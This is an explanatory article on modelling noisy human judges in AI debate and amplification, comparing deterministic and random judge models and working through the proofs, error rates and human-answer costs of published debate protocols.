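# Modelling noisy human judges in debate and amplification

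## What the human judge does in debate and amplification

Debate and amplification, both proposed by researchers at OpenAI in 2018, are methods for training AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Each method breaks a hard question into pieces that a person can judge, and people's answers are the only standard of correctness in training. But the same person may give different answers on different days, two people may disagree about the same sentence, and sometimes nearly everyone makes the same mistake. A theory of these methods has to represent the person mathematically, and the choice of representation affects what the theory can prove.

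*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems, the debaters, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge (a person, or a model standing in for one) reads the exchange and names the winner. In one example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them resigns, believing that no further statement could change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the single line of argument the debaters chose to argue about, not a full list of considerations. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments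 can show whether this is true in a given setting.

In amplification, the person answers questions with a model's help instead of judging a debate. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version in which a person receives a question and thinks of a smaller question whose answer would help. A copy of the model answers it. After a fixed number of these subquestions, the person answers the original question, and the developers train the model to produce that answer directly. The improved model then helps the person with the next batch of questions. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses the term "amplification operator" for the step in which a person answers with the model's help. If the question is which of two designs for a city's transit system is better, the person might ask which design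 is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The person then weighs the replies, which requires value judgements about what risks are acceptable. Early in training, the model's replies are useless and the person is effectively working alone. The 2018 experiments used a hand-coded algorithm in place of the person, so they did not test how the method copes with a human whose judgements are inconsistent.

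### Where human answers enter

Human answers get into these systems at three points, and an error does different damage at each.

One kind of question the judge answers is the leaf question, the small question at the bottom of an argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a large code change. One debater wrote the code, and the other claims that a function returns a wrong value. The dispute narrows to one call to a software library, then to the library's documentation, and finally to which version of the library the production system runs. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code. In amplification, the leaves are the questions the person can answer unaided.

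The human also gives the final verdict. In the original debate game, the judge weighs a whole exchange and picks a winner, and in amplification the person composes the final answer from the parts. In some later protocols, the human's judgment of a leaf also settles the verdict. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) propose one such protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. The human sees only the last remaining sub-claim, and the rules of the game use that single answer to decide which side wins. A mistake on one small question then makes the wrong debater win the entire debate.

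Verdicts also become training labels. The debaters' reward is the judge's decision, and since human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. Amplification trains on question-answer pairs, and in practice also uses a model that imitates the person's decisions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats debate as a way of producing labels and examines whether a weak judge assigns better rewards to a stronger model's answers after a debate than after reading the answer alone. Other verdicts can outweigh an isolated error, but if the judge makes the same mistake every time a certain kind of argument comes up, training will teach the debaters to use that argument.

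### The judge as a mathematical function

A *deterministic judge* is a function H: X → Y, where X is the set of questions that someone might put to the judge and Y is the set of possible answers, often just yes and no. H returns exactly one answer to each question, and it returns the same answer each time the question is repeated. Irving and colleagues use this form, with H standing for any reasonably fast algorithm that returns one bit, and they present it as an analogy for "fuzzy humans". Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) and Li and colleagues (2026) also give the judge one fixed answer per question.

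The *stochastic judge* is a function H: X → ΔY, where ΔY (read "delta Y") is the set of all probability distributions over Y. A distribution gives each possible answer a probability from 0 to 1, and the probabilities add up to 1. Given a question x, the judge draws each reply from the distribution H(x). When the only answers are yes and no, H(x) is determined by p(x), the probability of a yes. The deterministic judge is the special case in which p(x) is always 0 or 1.

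*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) covers both fixed and random judges. A fixed judge gives cleaner theorems because one query settles a leaf question, whereas the protocol has to sample a random judge's answers. The random-judge version also assumes that each reply is independent of the earlier ones. A person who remembers yesterday's answer and wants to look consistent violates that assumption. Researchers still use the paper's construction, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) restates it nearly unchanged.

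The proofs treat both kinds of judge as an *oracle*, a box that anyone in the protocol can query but nobody can look inside. A proof can use only the oracle's answers, not any facts about how people think. In the 2023 paper, the debaters' access to the oracle represents a model's learned sense of how people would answer. A query from the verifier (the procedure that decides the debate) represents asking a real rater, so the number of verifier queries measures how much human work the training needs.

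The two guarantees are *completeness* and *soundness*. Completeness means that a debater who honestly defends a true claim wins with at least some stated probability, whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that if an honest debater attacks a false claim, the protocol accepts the claim with at most some stated probability, whatever the opponent does. The completeness probability must be above one half and the soundness probability below it. With a deterministic judge and a suitable protocol, they can reach 1 and 0 respectively. A random judge leaves some chance of a wrong result, but repeating the debate and taking the majority outcome can shrink it.

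A claim counts as true here if a long procedure, consulting the oracle wherever it calls for human judgement, would end in yes. Soundness therefore protects against dishonest debaters but not against the oracle's mistakes, which are part of this definition of truth and which even a perfectly sound protocol will reproduce. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which deals with a person checking a single model's answer, accounts for human mistakes in its guarantee. Its bounds depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly, and anyone applying them has to supply both rates.

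### Ten raters, seven of whom say yes

The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues includes an example about reviewing studies of caffeine and learning. At one step, someone has to decide whether a study contains a clear methodological flaw. Suppose seven out of ten raters say that it does. There are at least three ways to interpret that result.

One possibility, the error reading, is that the study either has a clear flaw or doesn't, and some raters made mistakes. If it does have a flaw, and any rater on any occasion gets this right with probability 0.7, then the three who said no were wrong because they were tired or misread a table. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses the word "noise" only for this case, where unwanted variation hides the true label, and notes that fixing mistakes or clarifying the instructions can generally resolve it.

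On the share reading, the 70% is the answer. This study is a borderline case of "clear flaw", and the correct report is that a person will say yes about seven times in ten. The debate protocol for a random judge works this way. In the caffeine example, one debater states a probability of 3/4 that a human would see a flaw. If the other debater objects, the question goes to raters, and the first debater wins if the fraction who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4. A debater who said "certainly flawed" would lose, even though most raters see a flaw. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) takes a similar view of data labelling in general, arguing that ambiguity, uncertainty and genuine disagreement all produce plausible variation, and that sometimes several answers are correct.

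The mixture reading attributes the variation to differences between people. Seven raters hold a standard by which the study is flawed, three hold a looser one, and none of them is wavering. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) provides some evidence for this pattern. Annotators judged how one sentence bears on another and could choose more than one label if they were torn. They chose only one in 83% of responses, which suggests that much of the variation came from differences between individuals. This evidence is indirect, because a person can confidently choose one label today and a different one next week.

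The tally of seven to three fits all of these. Asking the same rater twice helps to tell them apart. If every reply is a fresh draw with a 0.7 chance of yes, the two replies match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If each rater has a settled view, they always match. Two different raters, drawn from a large population that splits 70 to 30, match 58% of the time under every reading.

| Reading | One rater, asked twice | Two different raters | Same rater, given more time and clearer instructions |
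| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error | 58% match | 58% match | yes becomes more likely |
| Share | 58% match | 58% match | yes stays near 70% |
| Mixture | 100% match | 58% match | each rater keeps the same answer |

Repeating the question unchanged can therefore distinguish the mixture reading from the other two, but can't distinguish those two from each other. To tell error from share, the second asking has to differ in a way that should remove slips. It is useful to compare how often people agree with themselves and how often they agree with each other, and some researchers collect both figures. *Error Span Annotation* (2024), a study of how people rate translations, had the same annotators mark the same documents again two months later, and also compared separate groups of annotators. The long gap matters because raters who remember their first answers will seem more consistent than they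 are.

Real raters fall somewhere between the extremes. The researchers behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare pairs of AI responses and repeat the task three days later. Over 75 comparisons, people preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of cases. Where the original preference was only slight, the figure was 17 of 29, or 58.6%, which happens to be almost exactly what a 70–30 judge would produce, though with 29 comparisons it could as easily be a coin flip. The 68% has more than one explanation too. It fits a judge who leans 80 to 20 on every comparison (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), and it fits people with firm views on 36% of the comparisons who guess on the rest (0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68). A third session wouldn't separate those two stories, since both imply three matching answers 52% of the time. It would take a fourth, and then the difference is 41% against 44%.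 (This arithmetic is rough, because participants could also answer "about the same".)

This kind of inconsistency is common in the data that developers train on. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that the typical annotator in two widely used datasets routinely gave scores at least 15 points apart on similar prompts. Some of those gaps may reflect real differences between the prompts, since they were not identical.

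### Random and systematic error

*Random error* varies each time the judge answers the same question, and averaging independent answers reduces it. *Systematic error* is a wrong answer that the judge gives consistently, so asking again does not remove it.

Under the error reading, suppose a study is flawed and each reply has a 0.7 chance of being correct. The majority of 11 independent replies is right about 92% of the time, and the majority of 51 is right more than 99% of the time. Now suppose the study is sound, but the raters share a misconception about its method that gives each reply a 0.7 chance of being "flawed". By the same calculation, the majority of 51 is wrong more than 99% of the time. Averaging therefore identifies which answer the judge tends to give, but the replies alone don't show whether that answer is correct.

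A deterministic judge has no random error, so any mistake it makes is systematic. A stochastic judge can make both random and systematic errors, and writing ΔY in place of Y does not limit the systematic ones.

Whether a mistake is systematic or random also depends on who answers when the question is repeated. If the study in the mixture reading is in fact flawed, each of the three dissenters is systematically wrong, and asking one of them fifty more times will bring fifty more noes. If a new rater answers each time, the dissenters' mistakes behave like random error and a majority vote removes them. Irving and colleagues suggest a vote among several randomly chosen judges as one remedy for belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion already seems true. The vote works only if most of the judges don't share the belief.

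People can disagree consistently without anyone being wrong. *Noise Correction on Subjective Datasets* (2023) separates random variation among annotators from systematic disagreement, which includes differences of opinion. If there is no agreed threshold for a "clear flaw", the three dissenters have made no mistake, and a majority vote discards their standard along with accidental errors.

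## The judge as a fixed function

The first mathematical model of debate leaves out all of this variation. Irving and colleagues use a deterministic judge, H, that returns 1 for true or 0 for false. H must run in polynomial time, so its running time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Computer scientists use polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible", so H has limited computing power but never makes a mistake. The debaters have unlimited computing power. Real raters are very different from H, but this model provides the main theoretical argument for debate, which is that a judge who can check only small things can, in principle, settle enormous questions.

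### Why more turns reach harder questions

With no debaters, H answers the question q by itself, and the questions it can answer this way form the class P. If one AI system, Alice, supplies a piece of evidence x, such as a completed sudoku grid, H can check it. The answer is yes if H accepts some x, written ∃x H(q, x) = 1. The questions H can answer with this help form the class NP. As far as anyone knows, NP contains many problems that H could not solve unaided, because checking a sudoku is easier than solving one.

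The vacation debate adds an opponent. Alice names a destination x, Bob names an alternative y, and H picks the better of the two. Against a perfect opponent, Alice wins only if her destination beats every alternative: ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, where ∀y means "for every y". So Alice must name the best place to win, even though H compares only two places and never sees the full list.

| Turns | Condition for a yes | Class |
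| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | H(q) = 1 | P |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P |
| polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1 | PSPACE |

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. By reusing the same memory, such a computer can run for exponentially many steps. It could work out perfect play in a game of Go with a turn limit, or simulate a physical process for an exponentially long time if the state of the process at each moment has a small description. Most complexity theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

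The proof that debate reaches PSPACE starts from a textbook theorem that turns any PSPACE problem into a formula like the one in the last row of the table, with a polynomial-time H at the end. Alice makes the "there exists" moves and Bob makes the "for every" moves, so Alice can force a win exactly when the answer is yes. Determinism matters because it means H gives each finished debate one definite winner. Working backwards from the endings then shows which debater can force a win from each position. A random judge would attach only a probability to each ending, so neither debater could force a win.

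The theorem also lets the theorist choose H to suit the problem, which can't be done with human judges. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and take it to suggest that, above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do. Whether people are above that threshold is an empirical question.

### The midpoint method

A judge with limited time can check a computation with exponentially many steps if the debaters repeatedly halve the part they disagree about until it is small enough to check.

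Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. The rules require her to say how many are below 8 as well. She correctly says four, which commits her to three primes from 8 to 15, where there are only two. Bob points to that half. Alice splits her three into two primes from 8 to 11 and one from 12 to 15, and Bob points to 8 to 11, which contains only one. Alice then claims one prime in 8–9 and one in 10–11. Bob points to 8–9, and Alice has to say which of the two numbers is prime. She picks 9. H checks only that number, finds that it is three times three, and Alice loses.

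When Alice's total for a range is false, she can choose where to put the lie, but her figure for at least one half must be wrong, because two correct figures would add up to a correct total. If Alice is honest, every figure she gives is true, so Bob has no false half to point to. Each round halves the range, so a debate over all numbers of up to 100 bits, about 10³⁰ of them, lasts 100 rounds. The judge does some addition and tests one number.

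The same method works for any long computation. A *configuration* is a complete snapshot of a computer partway through its work, including the contents of its memory. Alice claims that a computation starting in one configuration reaches another after T steps, and she states the configuration halfway through. Bob runs both halves himself and names the one that is wrong. Alice then states the midpoint of that half, and they repeat the process until they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. A computation of a million steps takes 20 rounds. The method requires every step to have only one correct result, so it fails for computations that involve chance, where a dishonest debater can choose the chance outcomes.

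### Debaters with limited computing power

The 2018 model assumes that Bob can run the halves himself, even if they contain exponentially many steps. No real AI system can do that. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore asked what debate can achieve if the honest debater has time to run the computation only about once, while the dishonest debater can still compute without limit.

They consider a procedure M that takes T steps and uses S units of memory. In practice M would be a set of instructions in ordinary language. Some steps ask the oracle a question of at most l bits. Everyone knows M, and Alice claims that it outputs yes. The verifier applies the rules, and people answer only the questions it asks the oracle, whereas in the 2018 model H judges the whole debate.

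Theorem 5.1 in the paper applies the midpoint method to this setting. Alice runs M once, and Bob reruns about as many steps in total, so each takes O(T log T) time, meaning at most a constant multiple of T log T. The logarithmic factor comes from keeping track of the position in memory. The verifier reads about log T configurations of size S and checks one step, which takes O(S log T) time. The number of human questions is O(1), meaning it does not grow with T, and in the proof it is at most one.

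The verifier still has to read snapshots of the entire memory, which is slow if S is large. Theorem 5.3 avoids this with *cross-examination*, in which the parties can question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other, so that inconsistent answers show. With a language model, developers can get the same effect by removing the earlier messages from its context. Cross-examination also allows the verifier to read selected parts of the debate and skip the rest. The protocol has three steps:

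1. Alice writes out the whole transcript of M, with the result of every step.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The verifier reads only those entries and carries out the step, asking a person if the step calls for human judgement. Alice wins if the result matches her entry, and Bob wins if it doesn't.

If Alice's transcript is correct, Bob has no wrong entry to name, so she always wins. If M ends in no, any transcript that ends in yes contains an entry that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. Bob runs M, finds such an entry and names it, so he always wins. Completeness is therefore 1 and soundness is 0, as in Theorem 5.1.

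| | Debater time | Verifier time | Human questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate as modelled in 2018 | unlimited | polynomial | not counted separately |
| Theorem 5.1, midpoint method | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
| Theorem 5.3, whole transcript | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues have in mind tasks such as drafting a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions but nobody can afford to have an expert read the whole document for every training example. Under Theorem 5.3, the expert would read only the disputed passage. The result also covers tasks where Alice must first write down a proposed solution, and M is then the procedure for checking it.

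Two conditions are important. The transcript must be one that a sufficiently patient person could check from beginning to end, and the honest debater must correctly predict that person's answer at every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the second condition may be too much to expect of AI systems. A fixed judge at least makes it easier to meet, because the debater has only one answer per question to learn.

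An obvious alternative is to use one untrusted AI system and no opponent. The theorem IP = PSPACE says that a single prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of anything in PSPACE, but it can fail when the computation consults an oracle. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that if a conclusion depends on every one of many human answers, a lone prover can falsify one of them, and the verifier would have to check them all to catch it. In a debate, the opponent points to the false answer, so the debate theorems hold for any fixed oracle. But Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally capable systems, one of them truthful, which developers may not have. They instead use a single prover for certain computations, including those whose outcome stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong.

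*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate the verifier has to read, assuming a deterministic verifier and debaters with unlimited computing power. If a circuit of s logic gates computes the answer, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough: log₂ s to read which gate Bob has named, and three to read that gate's output and its two inputs. The paper gives a figure of around 20 bits for a million-bit input, but this is closer to the minimum that applies whenever the answer depends on every bit of the input. By the paper's own formula, a circuit with a million gates takes 23 bits, and one with a trillion gates takes 43. These numbers are tiny, but they count bits read, not questions put to people.

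### When the deciding answer is noisy

In these protocols the outcome can rest on a single human answer, and the guarantees assume that it is right. In their conference slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the noisiness of human judgement first among the challenges to the 2018 model. It is easy to work out what noise does to the deterministic protocols. (The figures in this part are simple arithmetic from the rules of the protocols, not published results.)

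Suppose that every question has a right answer, which the debaters know, and that the human judge gives the wrong one with probability η, independently each time. If Alice is honest, Bob has no real error to name, so he names a step that calls for human judgement and hopes the judge gets it wrong. Alice then wins with probability 1 − η. If Alice is dishonest, she puts her lie in such a step. Bob names it, and the judge wrongly sides with Alice with probability η. So completeness falls from 1 to 1 − η, and soundness rises from 0 to η. At η = 0.2, a dishonest debater can win one debate in five instead of none. If some questions are harder than others, η has to be the error rate on the hardest one, not the average, because the dishonest debater will steer the debate towards it.

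Honesty remains the better strategy as long as the judge's error rate η is below one half, because the honest side still wins more often than not. The honest side's chance of losing also doesn't grow with the length of the argument. Someone who answers 400 questions with a 1% chance of error on each gets them all right only about 2% of the time, since 0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018. In the debate, a person judges only one of the 400 questions, so the honest side wins 99% of the time.

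To bring the error down further, the verifier can put the last question to m people, where m is odd, and go with the majority. There is no need to repeat the rest of the debate. Chen and colleagues suggest much the same safeguard, either asking several people or rephrasing the question. For the majority to be wrong, the fraction of wrong answers has to exceed its expected value η by at least ½ − η, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, limits how often that happens:

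P(majority is wrong) ≤ exp(−2m(½ − η)²)

For η = 0.2 and m = 15, the bound is exp(−2.7), or about 6.7%. The true error is much lower. The majority is wrong only if at least 8 of the 15 answers are wrong, which has a binomial probability of 0.42%, compared with 20% for a single answer. The bound is still useful because it is easy to solve for m. The error is at most δ whenever m ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2(½ − η)²).

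| Error rate of one answer (η) | Error of a majority of 15 | Answers that the bound requires for an error below 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.003% | 15 |
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 27 |
| 0.3 | 5.0% | 59 |
| 0.4 | 21% | 231 |
| 0.45 | 35% | 923 |
| 0.5 | 50% | no number is enough |

None of these numbers depends on T, so even the repaired protocol uses a fixed amount of human work per debate. But as people approach an even split, the number of answers needed quadruples each time the distance between η and one half halves. The answers also have to be independent, which they aren't if the raters share a misconception.

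Suppose half of all competent raters see a clear flaw in the caffeine study and half don't. Asking more raters wouldn't reveal a right answer, because people don't have one. H must return 0 or 1, and neither describes what people think. Fifteen raters will always produce a majority, but a second group of fifteen will produce the opposite majority half the time. Whichever answer an honest Alice writes in her transcript, Bob can challenge it and win half the time. With a split of 52 to 48 there is a majority, but the bound requires more than 5,700 answers to find it with 99% confidence, and the transcript would then record the near tie exactly as it would a unanimous verdict.

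### The case for a fixed judge

A deterministic judge is a good model for questions on which people mostly agree, partly because it makes proofs simpler. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove Theorem 5.3, which uses a deterministic judge, in three short paragraphs, while their proof for a random judge takes several pages of nested probability estimates.

Perfect completeness, meaning that an honest debater never loses, is useful in itself because a single honest loss shows that either the debater made a mistake or the judge isn't the function the theory assumes. If completeness is 0.8, honest losses are routine, and it takes many debates to notice a problem.

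Making the verifier deterministic also gives up very little. A verifier could choose at random which bits of the debate to read, and in other areas of computer science such randomness often saves work. In a 2026 paper on how much a verifier must read, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that randomness saves almost nothing here. When the answer depends on all n bits of the input, even a verifier that may err a third of the time must read at least log₂ n − 3 bits. This result covers randomness in the verifier's rules, not in people, and the paper leaves open how much reading questions about human values require.

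Finally, developers can sometimes make a judge deterministic. A language model that samples its replies uses random numbers generated from a starting value called a *seed*, and running the same software with the same seed and input gives the same reply. If the developers fix the seed in advance, the model becomes a function of its input, as the theorems require. Irving and colleagues consider fixing the seed for simulations that involve chance. Writing the seed into the question makes the simulation deterministic, so the midpoint method works again. They doubt, however, that real AI systems could learn to play the resulting game, especially if the simulated process is chaotic. A fixed seed also makes the judge repeat any error it makes on a given input, and debaters may learn to exploit that error. Human judges have no seed to fix, so developers have to use a majority vote instead.

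## The judge as a random function

The deterministic protocols end with Bob naming a wrong step. If the steps involve chance, a dishonest transcript may not contain one. Suppose a procedure flips a fair coin twenty times and Alice reports twenty heads. Any one flip could have come up heads, so Bob has no false step to name, but twenty fair flips all come up heads only about once in a million tries (1 in 2²⁰). Irving and colleagues described this problem in 2018 and left it open.

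The same thing can happen with human judgements. Suppose a review covers twenty borderline studies of caffeine and learning, each of which half of all raters would call clearly flawed. If Alice can fill in the answers herself, she can reject the ten studies that found no benefit and keep the ten that found one, so that the review reaches the conclusion she wants. Half of all raters would still back each decision, and a typical reviewer would also reject about ten studies.

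Fixing the random seed would stop this in theory, but Irving and colleagues doubted that AI systems could learn the resulting game. They don't explain why, though one clear reason is that a debater would have to know what happens halfway through a simulation under those exact random numbers, rather than just what usually happens. In a chaotic process, one early mistake changes everything that follows.

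They also suggested that Bob could point to a statistic that moved implausibly, such as the share of heads. They doubted that such a statistic always exists, and in the caffeine example the share of rejected studies doesn't reveal a problem. Bob could instead present a second, equally plausible run that leads to a different answer. This would be evidence that sample runs can't settle the question, but a dishonest Bob could do the same against a typical run.

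### Drawing the outcomes jointly

In the 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice states only how likely each outcome is, and a random number that neither debater controls picks the outcome. The procedure M now consults a stochastic judge, so its final answer can vary from run to run. Alice claims that M outputs yes with a probability of at least 2/3. The protocol covers questions where this probability is either above 2/3 or below 1/3. For each step of M, the debate goes as follows:

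1. Alice states a probability p̂ ("p-hat") that the next entry in the transcript is a 1, given the earlier entries it depends on. If the step puts a question to the judge, p̂ is her estimate of how often people would say yes.
2. The debaters draw a random number z together. A separate copy of each debater picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's pick. Adding the two and dropping any whole part gives z.
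3. The entry is 1 if z is at most p̂, and 0 otherwise.
4. Bob either lets the debate continue or aborts it, in effect claiming that p̂ is wrong.

If Bob aborts, the verifier asks the judge the disputed question r times and computes the fraction of yes answers. Alice loses if this fraction differs from p̂ by a set tolerance or more, and otherwise she wins. If Bob never aborts, the last entry in the transcript is the verdict.

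The joint draw works because z is uniformly random as long as either of the two numbers is. Suppose Bob's copy always picks 0.41 and Alice's copy picks at random. If Alice's copy picks 0.83, the sum is 1.24 and z is 0.24. Bob's fixed choice moves every possible result the same distance around a circle, so they all remain equally likely. A debater who saw the other number first could still steer z, so the protocol needs cross-examination to keep the copies apart. Alice also has to commit to p̂ before she learns z, or she could move p̂ to whichever side of z suited her. Bob sees the outcome before he decides whether to abort, but this hardly helps him because the verifier checks p̂, not the outcome. If he aborts because an honest draw went against him, he will almost always lose.

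In the caffeine example, M is a research plan in ordinary language to find the studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and run the statistics. The judge decides whether a study has a clear flaw, and Alice says that 3/4 of raters would see one. If z is 0.24, the transcript records a flaw and the study is left out. If z is 0.81, the study stays in, even though most raters would have rejected it. In both cases, Bob can object only to Alice's figure of 3/4.

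This also handles the coin flips. Alice has to state a probability of 1/2, or very close to it, twenty times, and the chance of twenty heads is again roughly one in a million.

### What Theorem 6.2 guarantees

Theorem 6.2 in the 2023 paper states what this protocol achieves. The resources the protocol needs depend on the Lipschitz constant K, which bounds how much M's probability of outputting yes can change when the judge's answer probabilities change slightly. T is again the number of steps in M, and l is the length of a question to the judge.

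| | Theorem 5.3, fixed judge | Theorem 6.2, random judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debater time | O(T log T) | O(K²T log T) |
| Verifier time | O(l log T) | O(K² + l log T) |
| Human questions | O(1) | O(K²) |
| Completeness | 1 | 3/5 |
| Soundness | 0 | 2/5 |

Alice's probabilities are estimates, so even an honest Alice is slightly wrong at most steps. Suppose that each of her figures is within 1/d of the truth. The debate then behaves as if M had consulted a judge whose answer probabilities differ from the real judge's by less than 1/d. By the definition of K, this difference changes M's probability of yes by less than K/d. The protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up, which keeps the change below 1/150.

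An honest Alice therefore starts from 2/3 and loses at most 1/150 to imprecision. The proof then multiplies by 49/50 for the chance that one of her estimates is badly off, and by 49/50 again for the chance that the verifier gets an unlucky sample. This gives (2/3 − 1/150) × (49/50)² ≈ 0.634, which is above 3/5. When the claim is false, a dishonest Alice starts from 1/3 and gains at most 1/150 from imprecision, plus 1/25 and 1/50 from sampling failures. The total is exactly 2/5, which is presumably where the 150 comes from.

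Most of the gap between 3/5 and certainty comes from M, which may output yes only two times in three even when the claim is true. If M output yes for true claims 99% of the time, an honest Alice would win at least 94% of debates by the same calculation. Taking the majority outcome of 231 debates would also reduce an error rate of 2/5 to below 1%, by the Hoeffding bound used for a panel of raters.

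### Twenty million answers

The O(K²) in the theorem hides a very large constant. The protocol sets the tolerance at 1/(4d) and the number of human answers at r = 192d² log 100. For K = 1, d is 150 and the tolerance is 1/600, or a sixth of a percentage point. If Alice says 3/4, the raters' share has to fall between 74.83% and 75.17%. A panel of ten can't produce a share in that range, because seven out of ten is too low and eight is too high.

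The paper does not give a base for "log". For K = 1, r is 8.6 million with base 10, 19.9 million with the natural logarithm and 28.7 million with base 2. The proof requires the natural logarithm. It uses a Chernoff bound (a limit on how far a sample average strays from the true probability), under which an average of N answers misses by s or more with probability below 2e^(−s²N/3). Substituting s = 1/(8d) and N = 192d² log 100 gives 2e^(−log 100), which equals the required 1/50 only if the logarithm is natural. So for K = 1 the verifier needs about 20 million human answers to settle one dispute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues kept the same constants in the version published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2024.

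The theorem also has a version in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The researchers wrote it mainly to learn Lean, and Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called it "a fairly simple theorem". In the Lean code, the random draw is built into the protocol, so the debaters don't have to produce it together. The numerical constants also differ, so the figure of 20 million applies only to the published protocol. The 2023 paper advises readers who are unsure to trust the constants in Lean. According to Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, an entry in an index of Lean packages, the code proves correctness and counts only oracle queries as time, leaving out memory use. It also applies the Lipschitz condition to one question at a time instead of all questions at once, which makes the theorem slightly stronger.

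The published protocol has several margins of error that fit inside one another.

| Margin | Formula | For K = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likely error of an honest debater's own estimate | below 1/(8d) | 1/1,200 |
| Gap at which the verifier rules against Alice | 1/(4d) | 1/600 |
| Gap at which an honest Bob aborts | 1/(2d) | 1/300 |
| Error per step that the proof can absorb | below 1/d | 1/150 |

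Bob waits for a gap of 1/300, twice the verifier's threshold of 1/600, because his estimate and the verifier's may each be off by up to 1/1,200. Even if both errors favour Alice, the verifier still measures a gap of at least 1/300 − 2/1,200 = 1/600, and Bob wins.

Developers could skip the debate and run M once with real people answering every question, which takes at most T human answers. If the claim is true, they would get a yes more than two times in three. A debate that ends in an abort uses less human work than this only if M contains more than about 20 million questions for the judge when K = 1, or about 2 billion when K = 10. (The comparisons here and in the rest of this part are arithmetic from the paper's bounds, not published results.)

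The average number of human answers per debate could be much lower, because the verifier asks people only when Bob aborts. If one training debate in a thousand ended in an abort, the average would be about 20,000. After training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues envisage no human answers. The two models still debate, and users trust Alice's output unless Bob aborts.

Some of the 20 million answers are required only because the proof uses a loose bound, and Hoeffding's inequality gives the same reliability with 3.3 million. Most of those are needed because the tolerance is narrow, and it could be much wider if M gave clearer answers. Suppose M says yes at least 90% of the time when the claim is true and at most 10% of the time when it is false. For K = 1, d could then be 5 instead of 150, and the tolerance would be five percentage points. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 3,700 answers would be enough,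 with completeness of about 0.67 and soundness of about 0.36. That is still a lot of people to ask about one study, but a developer could consider doing it.

### Assumptions about the judge and the debaters

The 2024 version of the paper describes each of the judge's answers as coming from a randomly chosen person. That avoids the problem of raters remembering their earlier answers. But the theorem requires the answers to be independent, and they may still not be, because other influences can push many people in the same direction.

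With such a narrow tolerance, even a tiny correlation between answers matters. Suppose 75% of people would normally see a flaw in the study, and Alice correctly reports this figure. Suppose also that chance events, such as a research scandal in the news during the week of the survey, give any two answers a correlation of 0.0001. However many people the verifier asks, the standard deviation of the result can't fall below √(0.0001 × 0.75 × 0.25), or 0.43 percentage points, which is more than twice the tolerance of 0.17 points. If the results are roughly normally distributed, an honest Alice would lose about 70% of disputes.

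Independence also means that the model can't represent one person's consistent standard. Suppose 70% of raters apply a strict standard that rejects all of ten similar studies, and 30% apply a loose one that rejects none. A single rater chosen at random would then have a 70% chance of rejecting all ten. The protocol makes a new draw for each study, so it typically rejects about seven, and rejects all ten only 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰). The resulting review mixes different raters' standards and may not match what any of them would write alone. M could reduce this problem by stating a standard in each question.

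The debaters have to predict how often people would say yes. In the honest strategy, a debater draws 192d² ln(100T) simulated answers at each step and reports the average. For K = 1 and a procedure of 1,000 steps, that is about 50 million answers per step. Generating them takes computing time but no human time, and they are useful only if the simulation matches real people to within a fraction of a percentage point.

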